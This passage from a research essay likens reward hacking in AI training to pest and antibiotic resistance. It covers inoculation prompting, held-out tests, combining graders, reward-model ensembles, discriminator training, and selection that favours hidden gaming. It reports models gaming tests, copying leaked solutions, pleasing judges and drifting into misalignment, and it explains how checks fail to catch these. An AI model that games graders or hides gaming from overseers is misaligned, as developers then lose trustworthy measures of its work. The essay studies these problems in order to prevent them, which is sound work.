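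They then mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversation. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. With a prompt that asked for answers in a code-like format, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the examples were insecure code. The harmless examples had mostly taught the model to avoid misaligned answers in ordinary conversation but not in code-like contexts.

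These experiments measured general misbehaviour, and no reward favoured honest answers. Reinforcement learning on well-disguised tasks could do better. But the results suggest that models readily pick up on differences between contexts, even when nobody tries to teach them to.

A model uses the same parameters for all its tasks, which partly makes up for the lack of mating. When training on tasks without loopholes strengthens honest work, the change can carry over to tasks with loopholes, much as moths from a refuge carry susceptibility alleles into a Bt field. Hacking learned on tasks with loopholes can also carry over to tasks without them. Resistant moths that mate with refuge moths can have vulnerable offspring, but a successful hack has no equivalent, and training makes the same hack more likely next time.

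The closest equivalent to a high dose may be penalising failed hacks as well as successful ones, which would remove some of the intermediate behaviour from which a working hack develops.

### Inoculation prompting

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) both developed inoculation prompting at the same time, in papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. The technique is to ask a model for the unwanted behaviour only during training.

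Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, but still often in capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere.

An instruction works only if the model connects it with the behaviour. Tan and colleagues trained a smaller model to speak Spanish when told that it was Bob. When they later trained it on Spanish answers in capitals, "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. A similar association between "Alice" and capital letters had a weaker effect.

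Wichers and colleagues tested the method on hacking by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen 2 on programs that passed a visible test by returning its expected answer but failed on other inputs. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the model later hacked less and solved more problems than when they didn't. With two of the four prompts, the model became better at the task than it was before fine-tuning, though every training example was a hack. Unrelated instructions worked much less well.

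The method also reduced flattery, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, but small changes in wording could alter its effect. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery far more than the same prompt with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually gave better protection, so it can be a problem when a model refuses to follow the prompt. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that such refusals were common with requests for harmful behaviour.

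Inoculation prompting resembles a refuge because it suspends a constraint during training. The model can hack without disobeying its instructions, so training no longer has to favour disobedience. This may be why it reduced wider misbehaviour so much in Anthropic's experiment. But inoculation leaves hacking with its full advantage, while a refuge lets susceptible insects compete with resistant ones on equal terms. Inoculation also works only if the model can tell contexts apart, and that same ability makes a refuge of loophole-free tasks fail.

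The reward doesn't ensure that the model will distinguish between hacking with permission and hacking without it. If every training prompt permits hacking, a model that hacks only with permission gets the same reward as one that always hacks. Which one training produces depends on what the model starts with and which behavior is easier to learn.

Results from reinforcement learning vary accordingly. Khalifa and colleagues found almost no hacking after training in their number game, while the experiments with overwritten tests had mixed results. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* found average hacking rates between 23% and 45% after inoculation, depending on the evaluation prompt, and the rates also varied a great deal between runs.

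The suppressed behaviour can also return. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with many ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question had the same format as those answers. After inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", nine of the ten resulting models almost never did so without a system prompt. When the researchers restored the inoculation prompt, the rate was nearly 100%. A prompt with the opposite meaning, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the behaviour back in some models.

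Other cues can have a similar effect. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) marked unsafe training examples with an invented word. Afterwards, prompts that mentioned quarantine, a sandbox or a simulation increased misaligned behaviour, with "quarantine" raising the measured rate from 0.21 to 0.51. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) may help explain this. The prompts that brought back the behaviour tended to produce internal activity similar to that of the training prompts, and this similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity in wording did. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in two sizes of one model.

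One remedy is to put a refuge inside the inoculated training. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds clean examples without the inoculation prompt. Some have neutral or unrelated prompts, and others have prompts that negate the instruction. This trains the model on good behaviour under wording close to the inoculation prompt, so fewer prompts trigger the unwanted behaviour afterwards. In reinforcement learning, tasks that withhold permission to hack and don't reward hacking could similarly favour a model that hacks only when asked. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) instead tests restoring the inoculation prompt and training the model to answer as it would without it.

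Inoculation also requires a developer to know which unwanted behaviour to permit and to describe it before training, as Wichers and colleagues point out. Their early experiments suggest that protection may weaken as training continues. Inoculation also made two of the six models they tested more likely to misbehave when prompted to. A developer could use the method for a known loophole that is impractical to close, but it is less suitable for one that nobody has found.

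### Evaluations kept out of selection

A test that plays no part in choosing what a model learns, or which model to keep, does not add to the selection pressure for gaming, so it can stay informative after other tests no longer are. Suppose a developer selects models with a check that 1% of candidates game and always pass, while the rest pass half the time. Keeping only the models that pass doubles the odds of gaming. If each new set of candidates resembles the models kept from the last, more than half will be gaming the check after seven rounds.

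A held-out test differs from a refuge because it does not help honest behaviour to spread. Sentinel plots in farming are a closer equivalent. *Extended Sentinel Monitoring of Helicoverpa zea Resistance to Cry and Vip3Aa Toxins* uses them to track resistance in sweet corn. A held-out test can show that a constraint has failed, but the developer then has to change something else. If they discard the model and train others until one passes, the test has become part of selection.

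Wichers and colleagues used held-out tests in this way in their coding experiment. Each prompt showed the model one test, and the researchers kept two others to judge the finished program. This let them separate real solutions from programs that passed only the visible test. The hidden tests did not influence the fine-tuning, so it could not have favoured programs written to pass them.

A test that is separate from training can still have the same loophole. *Maco-RL* (2026) found that its models copied existing solutions left in the files of programming tasks, both in training and on two evaluation benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and FeatureBench. A high score on those benchmarks could therefore have reflected the same gaming that training had rewarded. The developers removed the leaked solutions and protected the test files.

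Bt crops can have the same problem. *Helicoverpa zea* feeds on both maize and cotton, and in parts of the American South the two crops produce similar toxins. A maize field beside Bt cotton then doesn't work as a refuge, because it selects for the same resistance.

An evaluation can also miss a problem if it differs too much from training. The models Dubiński and colleagues studied looked safe on standard questions but misbehaved when the questions resembled their training data. A held-out test should therefore be similar enough to the training tasks to bring out habits learned there, but check the answers in a way that the same hack cannot pass.

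## Rotating, mixing and combining constraints

A refuge slows resistance by leaving part of the environment untreated. Farmers and doctors can also slow it by treating the whole environment and varying the treatments. Rotation uses several treatments in turn, mixing uses them at the same time on different targets, and combination uses them together on the same target. A hospital could give every patient drug A this month and drug B the next, give A to half its patients and B to the others, or give everyone both.

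A grader here is any test, reward model or judge that scores a model's attempts. A developer with two graders can switch between them every hundred training steps, send each task to one of them, or reward only attempts that satisfy both.

### What each schedule assumes

Rotation, which hospitals call cycling, works only if resistance to a treatment declines while the treatment is out of use. This requires resistant organisms to reproduce less successfully than susceptible ones when the treatment is absent. Raymond (2019), in *Five rules for resistance management in the antibiotic apocalypse*, warns against relying on this. Bacteria often carry several resistance genes on the same ring of DNA, so using drug B can maintain resistance to drug A. Enough resistance may remain for it to return quickly when doctors resume using drug A.

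Mixing relies on giving different patients different drugs. Resistance to drug A gives a bacterium no advantage when it spreads to a patient taking drug B. This protection weakens if patients carry several kinds of resistant bacteria before treatment starts.

Combining drugs depends on more conditions than rotating or mixing them. Resistance to both drugs at once must be rare, and both should stay in the body for about the same time, or the longer-lasting one ends up working alone. Raymond cites a malaria treatment that paired artesunate with the longer-lasting mefloquine. Resistance to mefloquine was already common when doctors adopted the pair. That resistance and the mismatch in duration may both have contributed to later resistance to artemisinin drugs such as artesunate.

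All three schedules depend on weak cross-resistance, where cross-resistance means that one change defeats several treatments at once. Sometimes the opposite happens, and a mutation that protects bacteria from one drug makes them more sensitive to another. *Laboratory Evolution of Antimicrobial Resistance in Bacteria to Develop Rational Treatment Strategies* describes a proposal to rotate pairs of drugs with this relationship, such as gentamicin and cefuroxime, so that each drug removes the bacteria the other selected for. The idea still needs clinical trials. Raymond cites only one successful use of it against insects, in a programme that controlled the blackflies that spread river blindness.

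### The arithmetic of combination

Suppose one bacterium in a million resists drug A, one in a million resists drug B, and the two resistances are independent. Then one in a trillion resists both. An infection of a billion bacteria would contain about 1,000 that resist A and 1,000 that resist B, but would have only a 0.1% chance of containing one that resists both.

If r_A and r_B are the frequencies of the two independent resistances, and r_AB is the frequency of any single change that defeats both drugs, the frequency of double resistance is roughly

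r_AB + r_A·r_B

The first term can easily dominate. If just 1% of the bacteria that resist A do so through a mechanism that also defeats B, r_AB is one in 100 million, and the infection contains about ten bacteria that survive both drugs. If all the bacteria that resist A use such a mechanism, adding B achieves nothing. A weaker second drug could work better than B. If 1 in 1,000 bacteria resist it, but for reasons unrelated to their resistance to A, about one bacterium would survive instead of ten.

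The multiplication also assumes that both resistances are rare. If doctors first use A alone until half the bacteria resist it, double resistance rises from one in a trillion to one in two million. Raymond reports that in tuberculosis, earlier treatment with single drugs is a major risk factor for the failure of combinations.

### Crops with two toxins

Bt crops that produce two toxins are a combination in this sense. According to Raymond, effective combinations of insecticides became possible only when genetic engineering let plants produce several toxins at high levels. As with the bacteria, if one insect in a million is fully resistant to each toxin, one in a trillion is fully resistant to both.

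Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2003) compared the schedules directly in *Transgenic plants expressing two Bacillus thuringiensis toxins delay insect resistance evolution*. They kept diamondback moths on Bt broccoli in a greenhouse, starting with resistance alleles at frequencies of about 10% for one toxin and 20% for the other. After 24 generations, the moths had evolved less resistance to two-toxin plants than to single-toxin plants grown side by side. They also evolved resistance to the first toxin in a rotation faster than to the two-toxin plants. In a later experiment by the group, growing single-toxin plants next to two-toxin plants sped up resistance to the two-toxin plants, presumably because insects could acquire one resistance at a time.

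Field pests may not meet these assumptions. *Potential shortfall of pyramided transgenic cotton for insect resistance management* (Brévault, Heuberger and colleagues, 2013) reports that *Helicoverpa zea* selected for resistance to one Bt toxin survived better both on cotton producing only that toxin and on cotton producing a second toxin as well. American growers had already used the first toxin alone for years, and the tuberculosis example suggests that using one alone before combining them is the wrong order.

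### Trials in intensive care

Most of the hospital evidence compares cycling with mixing or with ordinary practice. *Cycling Empirical Antibiotic Therapy in Hospitals* (Abel zur Wiesch, Kouyos and colleagues, 2014) found 46 clinical studies of cycling, 11 of which were suitable for a meta-analysis. Infections fell from 30 per 1,000 patient-days under the hospitals' usual practice to 25 under cycling. Resistant infections, counted once for each scheduled drug they resisted, fell from 27 to 20, but the plausible reduction ranged from 0.4 to 14. When the analysis adjusted for bacteria that patients had brought into the hospital, the estimated reduction was only 3, which chance could explain.

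The order of the periods may also explain part of the benefit, since infection control may have improved as the studies went on. A later meta-analysis, *The Effect of Antibiotic‐Cycling Strategy on Antibiotic‐Resistant Bacterial Infections or Colonization*, separated 12 studies by design. Resistant bacteria were 27% less common during cycling in the nine studies where cycling followed the control period, but about 50% more common in the one where cycling came before mixing. The two multicentre studies that assigned the schedules at random found no significant difference.

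*Evaluation of a Mixing versus a Cycling Strategy of Antibiotic Use* (Cobos-Trigueros, Solé and colleagues, 2016) followed 969 patients over 35 months in one eight-bed intensive care unit in Barcelona. The unit alternated between mixing, in which each new patient received a different class of drug, and cycling, in which the preferred class changed every six weeks. Excluding an outbreak from an outside source, 19.3% of patients acquired resistant or potentially resistant bacteria during mixing and 15.4% during cycling, which was not a significant difference. Patients admitted during cycling were sicker on average, and the study had no preplanned statistical analysis.

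The largest trial, reported in *The effects of antibiotic cycling and mixing on antibiotic resistance* (van Duijn, Verbrugghe and colleagues, 2018), had a stronger design. It randomly assigned eight intensive care units in five countries to start with nine months of either cycling or mixing and then switch to the other. Cycling again meant changing the preferred drug class every six weeks. In monthly surveys, 23% of patients carried resistant bacteria during cycling (168 of 745) and 22% during mixing (184 of 853).

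This is good evidence that the two schedules had similar effects in these units, but it does not show that they had no effect. In the four months before the trial, 28% of patients carried resistant bacteria. No unit continued ordinary prescribing as a control, so the trial cannot show how much of the decline was due to the schedules.

Raymond argues that the conditions were also unfavourable. All three drug classes were β-lactams, and some bacterial enzymes can break down several kinds of β-lactam. Resistance was already common, and the schedules applied to single wards, whose patients and staff exchange bacteria with the rest of the hospital. Raymond reports that more successful trials of mixing used six treatments instead of three and covered whole hospitals. Incomplete adherence may also have mattered, since use of the two out-of-turn drug classes fell by only half to two-thirds during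 each cycle.

Beardmore, Peña-Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Antibiotic Cycling and Antibiotic Mixing*, conclude that the clinical data, covering nearly four million patient-days, are too variable to favour either cycling or mixing. They argue that more data of this kind may not help, since "cycling" includes both very good and very bad strategies. Suppose 90% of infections resist drug A and 10% resist drug B. Mixing the drugs equally gives 50% of patients a drug that works, compared with 90% if everyone gets B and 10% if everyone gets A. As resistance changes, the best strategy in this simple model is always to use the drug that fewer infections currently resist, and the worst is always to use the other. Both strategies switch between drugs over time, so both count as cycling, and mixing falls between them. A hospital's knowledge of current resistance may therefore matter more than which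 schedule it adopts.

The evidence for combination is also mixed. Raymond describes a review of 171 clinical trials that found combinations reduced the share of infections that developed resistance from 5.6% to 3.1%. Other reviews found no such advantage over single drugs, and some combinations have more side effects. Combinations have succeeded most clearly against HIV and tuberculosis, where resistance arises mainly by new mutation. Many hospital bacteria can instead acquire existing resistance genes from other bacteria.

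### Why the models disagree

The first mathematical models favoured mixing over cycling. *Evolutionary epidemiology models to predict the dynamics of antibiotic resistance* explains that, when cycling is slow, bacteria resistant to the current drug become common and most prescriptions stop working. But in the model of Abel zur Wiesch and colleagues, doctors switch a patient to the other drug if the first fails. This slows the rise of resistance enough for cycling to outperform mixing at intermediate cycle lengths. A 30-day cycle often worked well, cycles shorter than five days were no different from mixing, and very long cycles were worse.

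Tepekule, Uecker and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling antibiotic treatment in hospitals*, simulated a hospital with 500,000 randomly chosen sets of values for infection rates, mutation rates, fitness costs and other quantities, to avoid depending on one set of assumptions. For each set, they measured how much each strategy increased the number of uninfected patients over 360 days. Combination was best in 57% of cases, usually by a wide margin. It tended to fail when double resistance arose directly in treated patients at a tenth or more of the rate of single resistance, which is equivalent to a large r_AB in the earlier formula.

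The ranking also depends on what researchers measure. Uecker and Bonhoeffer (2021), in *Antibiotic treatment protocols revisited*, compared the three schedules in one of their own models. Combination was best and cycling was worst when measured by the number of uninfected patients in the first year. The ranking reversed when measured by the time until double-resistant infections reached 10% of all patients. Combination cured more people but also selected directly for bacteria that survive both drugs. The second measure is flawed because a hospital that treated nobody would score perfectly on it. Uecker and Bonhoeffer therefore prefer measures of overall treatment success, but they recommend reporting resistance too, because it limits future treatment.

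*Comparing treatment strategies to reduce antibiotic resistance* (Angst, Tepekule et al., 2021) tested the schedules side by side in a laboratory. The experiment used a robot to simulate hospitals of 94 patients, each represented by a small well that might contain *E. coli*. Every day the robot moved samples to fresh wells with the scheduled drugs, spread some infections and replaced some patients. When no resistant bacteria came in from outside, combination cleared the infected wells throughout the 40 days. Cycling and mixing did about as well as each other, and both beat either drug alone. When some new patients carried bacteria resistant to both drugs, combination lost its advantage and resistance to both drugs became common under every schedule.

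Combination uses two drugs at once, so its advantage could have come from the higher total dose. Angst and colleagues halved the concentration of each drug, and the combination still prevented double resistance. In similar experiments where bacteria could pass resistance genes to one another, Muetter, Angst and colleagues (2024) found in *The impact of treatment strategies on the epidemiological dynamics* that combination was also the best way to suppress new double resistance.

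### Rotation and mixing with two graders

We can use the earlier selection formulas to compare AI training schedules. Suppose an honest attempt satisfies both graders with probability q and otherwise satisfies neither. One hack fools only grader A, and another fools both. Each pass earns a reward of 1.

Under natural policy gradient, the log-odds depend only on the sum of past reward differences, so rotation and mixing have the same long-run effect if the graders score equal shares of the attempts. The hack that fools only A gets an average reward of 0.5 under either schedule, so it spreads if q is below 0.5. With m graders, a hack that fools only one of them spreads if q is below 1/m.

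Combining the graders gives this hack no reward, so it becomes less common as long as the model sometimes succeeds honestly. The hack that fools both graders gets a reward of 1 under all three schedules, so it spreads whenever q is below 1.

Averaging the two graders' scores for every attempt works like mixing rather than combination, because a hack that fools only one grader still earns half the reward. To get the benefit of combination, a developer has to require a pass from both graders, take the lower score or multiply the scores.

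Another disadvantage of slow rotation is that a hack can become common before a switch, even if it declines in the long run. Let q be 0.6, so that the hack that fools only A gains 0.4 in log-odds per unit of time under A and loses 0.6 under B. If it starts at 0.1% and the developer switches every unit, it never exceeds 0.15%. If the developer switches every 20 units, it reaches 75% by the end of A's first turn and 5% by the end of A's second.

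Rotation and mixing are also weak when the format of a task reveals which grader will score it, because the model can learn one hack for each grader and use whichever applies. Ofria's digital organisms similarly recognised the test by its inputs. Combination avoids this problem because both graders score every attempt.

Combining graders increases the harm from false alarms. Suppose a model solves 80% of its tasks and each grader wrongly rejects 10% of correct solutions at random. With one grader, 72% of honest attempts pass, so a hack that fools the grader has an advantage of 0.28. With three graders, 58% of honest attempts pass all three, so a hack that fools them all has an advantage of 0.42. Adding graders removes the easier hacks but strengthens selection for any that remain.

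### Ensembles of reward models and their shared errors

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained language models against ensembles and used a larger reward model to stand in for people's true preferences. One method took the lowest score in the group, and another subtracted a penalty when the models disagreed. Both reduced the tendency for the proxy reward to rise while the true reward fell, and adding a small drift penalty prevented it.

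Later that year, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* Ensembles worked better than single reward models, especially when their members were pretrained separately and not just fine-tuned separately. But some forms of gaming persisted because every member made the same mistake. Just as resistance to one drug can extend to others of its class, a strategy that exploits one reward model may well exploit others trained on the same preference data.

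Shared errors matter more as the ensemble grows. Suppose 1% of hacks exploit a weakness common to three graders, and each grader misses 5% of the other hacks at random. Of 10,000 hacks, about 101 will pass all three graders, and 100 of those will use the common weakness. Training then reinforces almost only hacks that exploit that weakness. Before relying on an ensemble, a developer should therefore measure how often its members fail on the same attempts, which is hard to infer from their individual accuracy.

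Different graders can share a gap in their training data. In *HACKTRACE*, for example, detectors of several types scored badly on tasks with editable tests when their training examples included only successful exploits. A panel of these detectors would probably have had the same problem.

Combining judges could fail if they share the same tastes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that rewrote its own prompt to please a language-model judge. One revision adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% but did not change its precision in identifying defects. A second judge that liked the same vocabulary would have offered no protection.

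The idea of pairing drugs so that resistance to one increases sensitivity to the other may also be useful here. If one grader overrates long answers, a developer could pair it with one that underrates them, so that padding an answer raises its score from the first grader but lowers its score from the second. The developer would need to know the direction of each grader's errors, which is easier for length than for most other qualities.

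### Retraining the grader

A developer can also change a grader by training it on the model's latest attempts. An early example is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which people compared short clips of an agent's behaviour and a reward model learned from their choices. The researchers normally collected new comparisons as the agent improved. When they used only comparisons from the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. By 2022, Anthropic was updating its reward models and language models about once a week with new human feedback, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022).

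Wahi separates adaptation to a fixed grader from co-adaptation, in which the grader changes in response to the model. In Beardmore and colleagues' model, the best strategy is always to use the drug that bacteria currently resist least. Retraining the grader, an example of co-adaptation, is closer to this strategy than to rotation on a fixed timetable.

A grader retrained only on recent attempts may start to accept an old hack again, because it gets no more examples of that hack once the model stops using it. In SocioHack, by contrast, each patch stayed in the rules after the exploit it blocked had disappeared. Keeping a sample of old hacks in the grader's training data would be a simple precaution.

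### A grader trained alongside the model

*Right in the Right Way* (July 2026) kept gaming rare in the number game by rewarding the model for resembling demonstrations. Its method, Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (VARL), uses a second network, the discriminator, which is retrained throughout training to distinguish the model's answers from demonstrations. The model's reward is the ordinary test result, 1 or 0, multiplied by the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the answer is a demonstration. An answer has to do well on both, so VARL combines two graders, one of which keeps changing.

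The demonstrations for the number game came from o4-mini, and a tenth of them gamed the test. The discriminator received the two returned files but not the model's reasoning. Gaming began to rise around step 30, then fell back to about 1%, while true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the same model on the demonstrations and trained it on the test alone, with either no drift penalty or a penalty at one of two strengths. It gamed the test more than 96% of the time in every case.

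We would expect this rise and fall if the discriminator penalises a hack for being common. If a kind of answer makes up a share ρ of the demonstrations and a share π of the model's answers, an ideal discriminator gives it a score of ρ/(ρ + π). The table applies this formula to the number game, treating all gamed answers as one kind and all honest answers as another. It counts only answers that pass the test, since the others earn nothing.

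| Gamed share of the model's passing answers | Score of a gamed answer | Score of an honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Gaming loses its advantage as it spreads, whereas a hack against a fixed test keeps or increases its advantage as the model neglects the real task. But the table shows that an ideal discriminator would favour gaming while it was rarer than in the demonstrations. Gaming would settle at 10% of passing answers if honest attempts always succeeded, and at about 21% if they succeeded 60% of the time.

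The measured rate was far lower than this, probably because the real discriminator could distinguish the model's gamed answers from o4-mini's. That is encouraging, but it makes the result harder to generalise, because a model that copied the demonstrators' way of cheating could be much harder to catch.

The researchers also tried adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them. In the number game, adding them worked less well because a gamed answer still earned the reward for passing even when the discriminator recognised it. On a separate task of fixing faulty programs, the two versions performed about equally. The discriminator in that task favoured small edits, which did not conflict with passing the tests. The number game result supports the argument for combining graders so that a hack has to satisfy all of them.

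Training two networks against each other can be unstable. In another experiment, for instance, when the discriminator read whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the model's stories swung up and down during training. Giving the discriminator summaries instead made training more stable.

### What a fair comparison would need

Researchers have compared several of these designs in training. Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles with single reward models, and the Pong experiment compared an updated reward model with a fixed one. *Right in the Right Way* compared multiplied rewards with added ones. It does not show how much VARL gained from retraining the discriminator, because its comparison runs used the test as the only grader. None of these experiments compared rotating, mixing and combining the same graders.

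A suitable experiment could use programming problems with three graders, each with its own planted loophole, and a fourth loophole that works on all three. Fine-tuning on a few examples could give the hacks that exploit the first three loopholes a starting share of about 0.1% each. The researchers would then vary the fourth hack's starting share from zero to 0.1%, much as Angst and colleagues varied whether double-resistant bacteria entered their simulated hospitals.

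The main conditions would be a single fixed grader, fast rotation, slow rotation, mixing (a randomly chosen grader for each problem), the average of all three graders' scores, and a requirement to pass all three. Another condition could use a small audit to find the grader the model is exploiting least, then switch to it. Under mixing, the same grader should score every attempt at a given problem, because GRPO compares those attempts with one another.

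A fair comparison has to account for the extra grading. If generating an attempt costs 1 and each grader costs g, an attempt costs 1 + g under rotation or mixing and 1 + 3g under combination. With cheap automatic tests (g = 0.1), the same budget buys 85% as many attempts under combination as under rotation or mixing. With expensive judges (g = 2), it buys only 43% as many. Sending an attempt to the next grader only if it passed the previous one would reduce this disadvantage, especially early in training when most attempts fail.

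The choice of measure could reverse the ranking, as in Uecker and Bonhoeffer's model. The researchers should therefore report both the number of honest solutions, judged by a checker that training never uses, and how much of the budget each condition had spent when the fourth hack reached 10% of attempts. Each condition would need at least ten runs, since three were too few to show how often screening failed in the experiments with overwritten tests.

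If the selection model is right, combination should do best when the fourth hack is absent and lose most of its advantage as that hack becomes more common at the start. Based on Tepekule and colleagues' threshold, one starting share to test is about 0.01%, a tenth of the share of each other hack. Fast rotation, mixing and averaging should perform about equally well, while slow rotation should produce large peaks in hacking. Two more conditions could each add a discriminator, retrained throughout in one and frozen after 50 steps in the other. Comparing them would measure how much of VARL's benefit comes from the retraining.

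## Selection among models, developers and firms

Selection can continue after a training run ends, but it then acts on whole models instead of single attempts, and the people selecting them can think ahead. The developer may release the model, retrain it or discard it, and customers may adopt it or choose a rival's. If it is an open-weight model, meaning its parameters are public, anyone can copy and modify it.

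### Developers who keep what passes

A developer's checks can remove gaming that training rewarded, but they can also select for gaming they don't detect. Both effects can occur in the same series of models.

Suppose 45% of a developer's candidate models work honestly, 50% game their tasks in a way the developer's checks usually detect, and 5% game them in a way the checks usually miss. The checks pass 60% of the honest models, 10% of those whose gaming is usually detected, and 90% of those whose gaming is usually missed. The developer keeps the models that pass, and the next set of candidates resembles them.

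| Rounds of selection | Honest | Detectable gaming | Hidden gaming | Candidates that pass the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 50% | 5% | 37% |
| 1 | 74% | 14% | 12% | 57% |
| 2 | 78% | 2% | 20% | 65% |
| 4 | 64% | Under 1% | 36% | 71% |
| 6 | 44% | Under 1% | 56% | 77% |

The first two rounds cut gaming from 55% to 22% of candidates. After that, hidden gaming takes over, because its ratio to honest work grows by half every round. The pass rate rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would see steady progress. An evaluation that wasn't used to select candidates could reveal the shift to hidden gaming.

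Models that hide their gaming become more common only because honest models fail the checks so often. If the checks passed 90% of honest models too, hidden gaming would level off at a tenth of the candidates. Making a check less likely to fail honest work can therefore help as much as making it harder to fool.

Real developers depart from this picture in two ways. They compare only a handful of candidates, so chance matters a great deal. A fault that affects 5% of models has a 60% chance of being absent from a group of ten. They also change how they train, as Anthropic did when a model began writing notes to an imaginary reviewer. Choosing between finished models could not have removed the cause of that habit, but changing the training still depended on someone noticing the notes.

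### A simulated population of models

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) studies this kind of selection over many generations. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has one number for its effect on the model's score in an alignment test and another for its true value to the world. A model's chance of being copied grows exponentially with its score.

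Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it raises the score but does harm. When the two numbers are normally distributed around zero with correlation ρ, the share of deceptive beliefs before any selection is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

This gives 25% if the test is unrelated to true value (ρ = 0), about 10% if ρ = 0.8, and 0% if the test is perfect. With the unrelated test, selection raised the deceptive share to about 35%. The final models' average true value was about zero with the unrelated test and 0.40 with the perfect one. But the final test scores were between 0.39 and 0.43 at every correlation, so nobody could tell from them whether the test measured anything useful.

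Eicher also tested remedies. Adding questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself, and true value fell slightly. Evaluators that improved at recognising true value lowered the deceptive share by about 4 percentage points, but test scores also fell. When Eicher combined both remedies with mutation, meaning random changes to what models inherit, the deceptive share fell by about 9 points, true value rose and test scores held steady.

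Eicher attributes this to synergy between the three. That may be right, but the simulation never tested them in pairs, so the new questions may have contributed nothing. The simulation also assumes better evaluators by raising the correlation between score and value, which is the hard part in practice.

In a version with three clusters of beliefs, Eicher started with 10% of beliefs in the deceptive cluster and ended with a deceptive share of 32%. The 32% includes every harmful belief that raises the score, even those from the other two clusters, so selection probably caused only part of the increase.

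In this simulation, harm counts against a model only through the test. No customer complains, and no developer investigates a failure and fixes its cause. The results illustrate well how selection on a flawed score can spread harmful traits unnoticed, but they don't show how quickly this happens among real models.

### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that competition will favour selfish AI systems, meaning those that spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

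The argument starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution: variation, inheritance and selection. AI systems meet all three, since there are many of them, developers build new ones from old ones, and some are copied more than others. As Boudry and Friederich describe it in *The Selfish Machine?*, Hendrycks then argues that evolution usually produces selfish creatures, because altruism arises only in special circumstances, such as among relatives or where others return the favour. AI systems that far surpassed humans would have neither of these reasons to help us.

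Competition creates pressure to loosen the constraints on AI agents. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. If a company earns more by giving its agent the looser rule, its rivals have to do the same or lose business. This can produce ruthless agents even if nobody wants them. A careful developer cannot prevent this alone, because others will supply the agents it refuses to build.

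Hendrycks also argues that natural selection still operates when humans choose which systems to keep, because they choose under competitive pressure and their choices mostly reflect what helps them compete. On this view, nearly all commercial AI development already amounts to natural selection.

The conclusion needs more than Lewontin's three conditions. The looser rule must remain profitable after fines, lawsuits and lost customers. Suppose it raises a company's profit by 3% a year, and regulators have a 2% chance each year of discovering it. A fine of more than one and a half years' profit would, on average, outweigh the gain. Competition must also be strong and systems must change quickly, or selection will be too weak to matter. Finally, governments and companies must fail to agree on limits that bind everyone. Hendrycks accepts that such an agreement could remove the pressure.

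### The domestication reply

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing, and many breeds are meek and obedient as a result. They argue that selfishness comes from blind selection among creatures that control their own reproduction. Boudry and Friederich consider current AI systems domesticated because people still decide which ones to develop, release and discard.

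They borrow from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith the idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, offspring inherit only from their parents and change in small, undirected steps. AI development is less Darwinian because developers copy ideas from rivals, make large, planned changes and, most importantly, select with foresight. Even if every change to a model were random, a developer could still choose the obedient versions.

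Market competition does not necessarily undo this. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, who care about safety and notice crashes. Boudry and Friederich note that the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that competition would weaken its standards. In both industries, regulation helped make safety profitable.

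These cases are encouraging, but failures in both industries are easier to recognise than failures in AI. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has far more uses, and so more ways to go wrong, and that its developers understand it less well. They reply that breeders managed for centuries without knowing any genetics. This is less reassuring given their own example of breeding that sometimes produced poisonous potatoes, because a grower who selected for size or yield would not have seen that fault.

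They also caution that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since people breed dogs to attack. Circumvention does not require selfishness, so it can spread even in a fully domesticated population whenever breeders judge by appearances, as the developer in the first table did. The domestication reply could therefore be entirely right about selfish AI without ruling out circumvention when a test rewards the wrong behaviour.

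### The exchange of 2026

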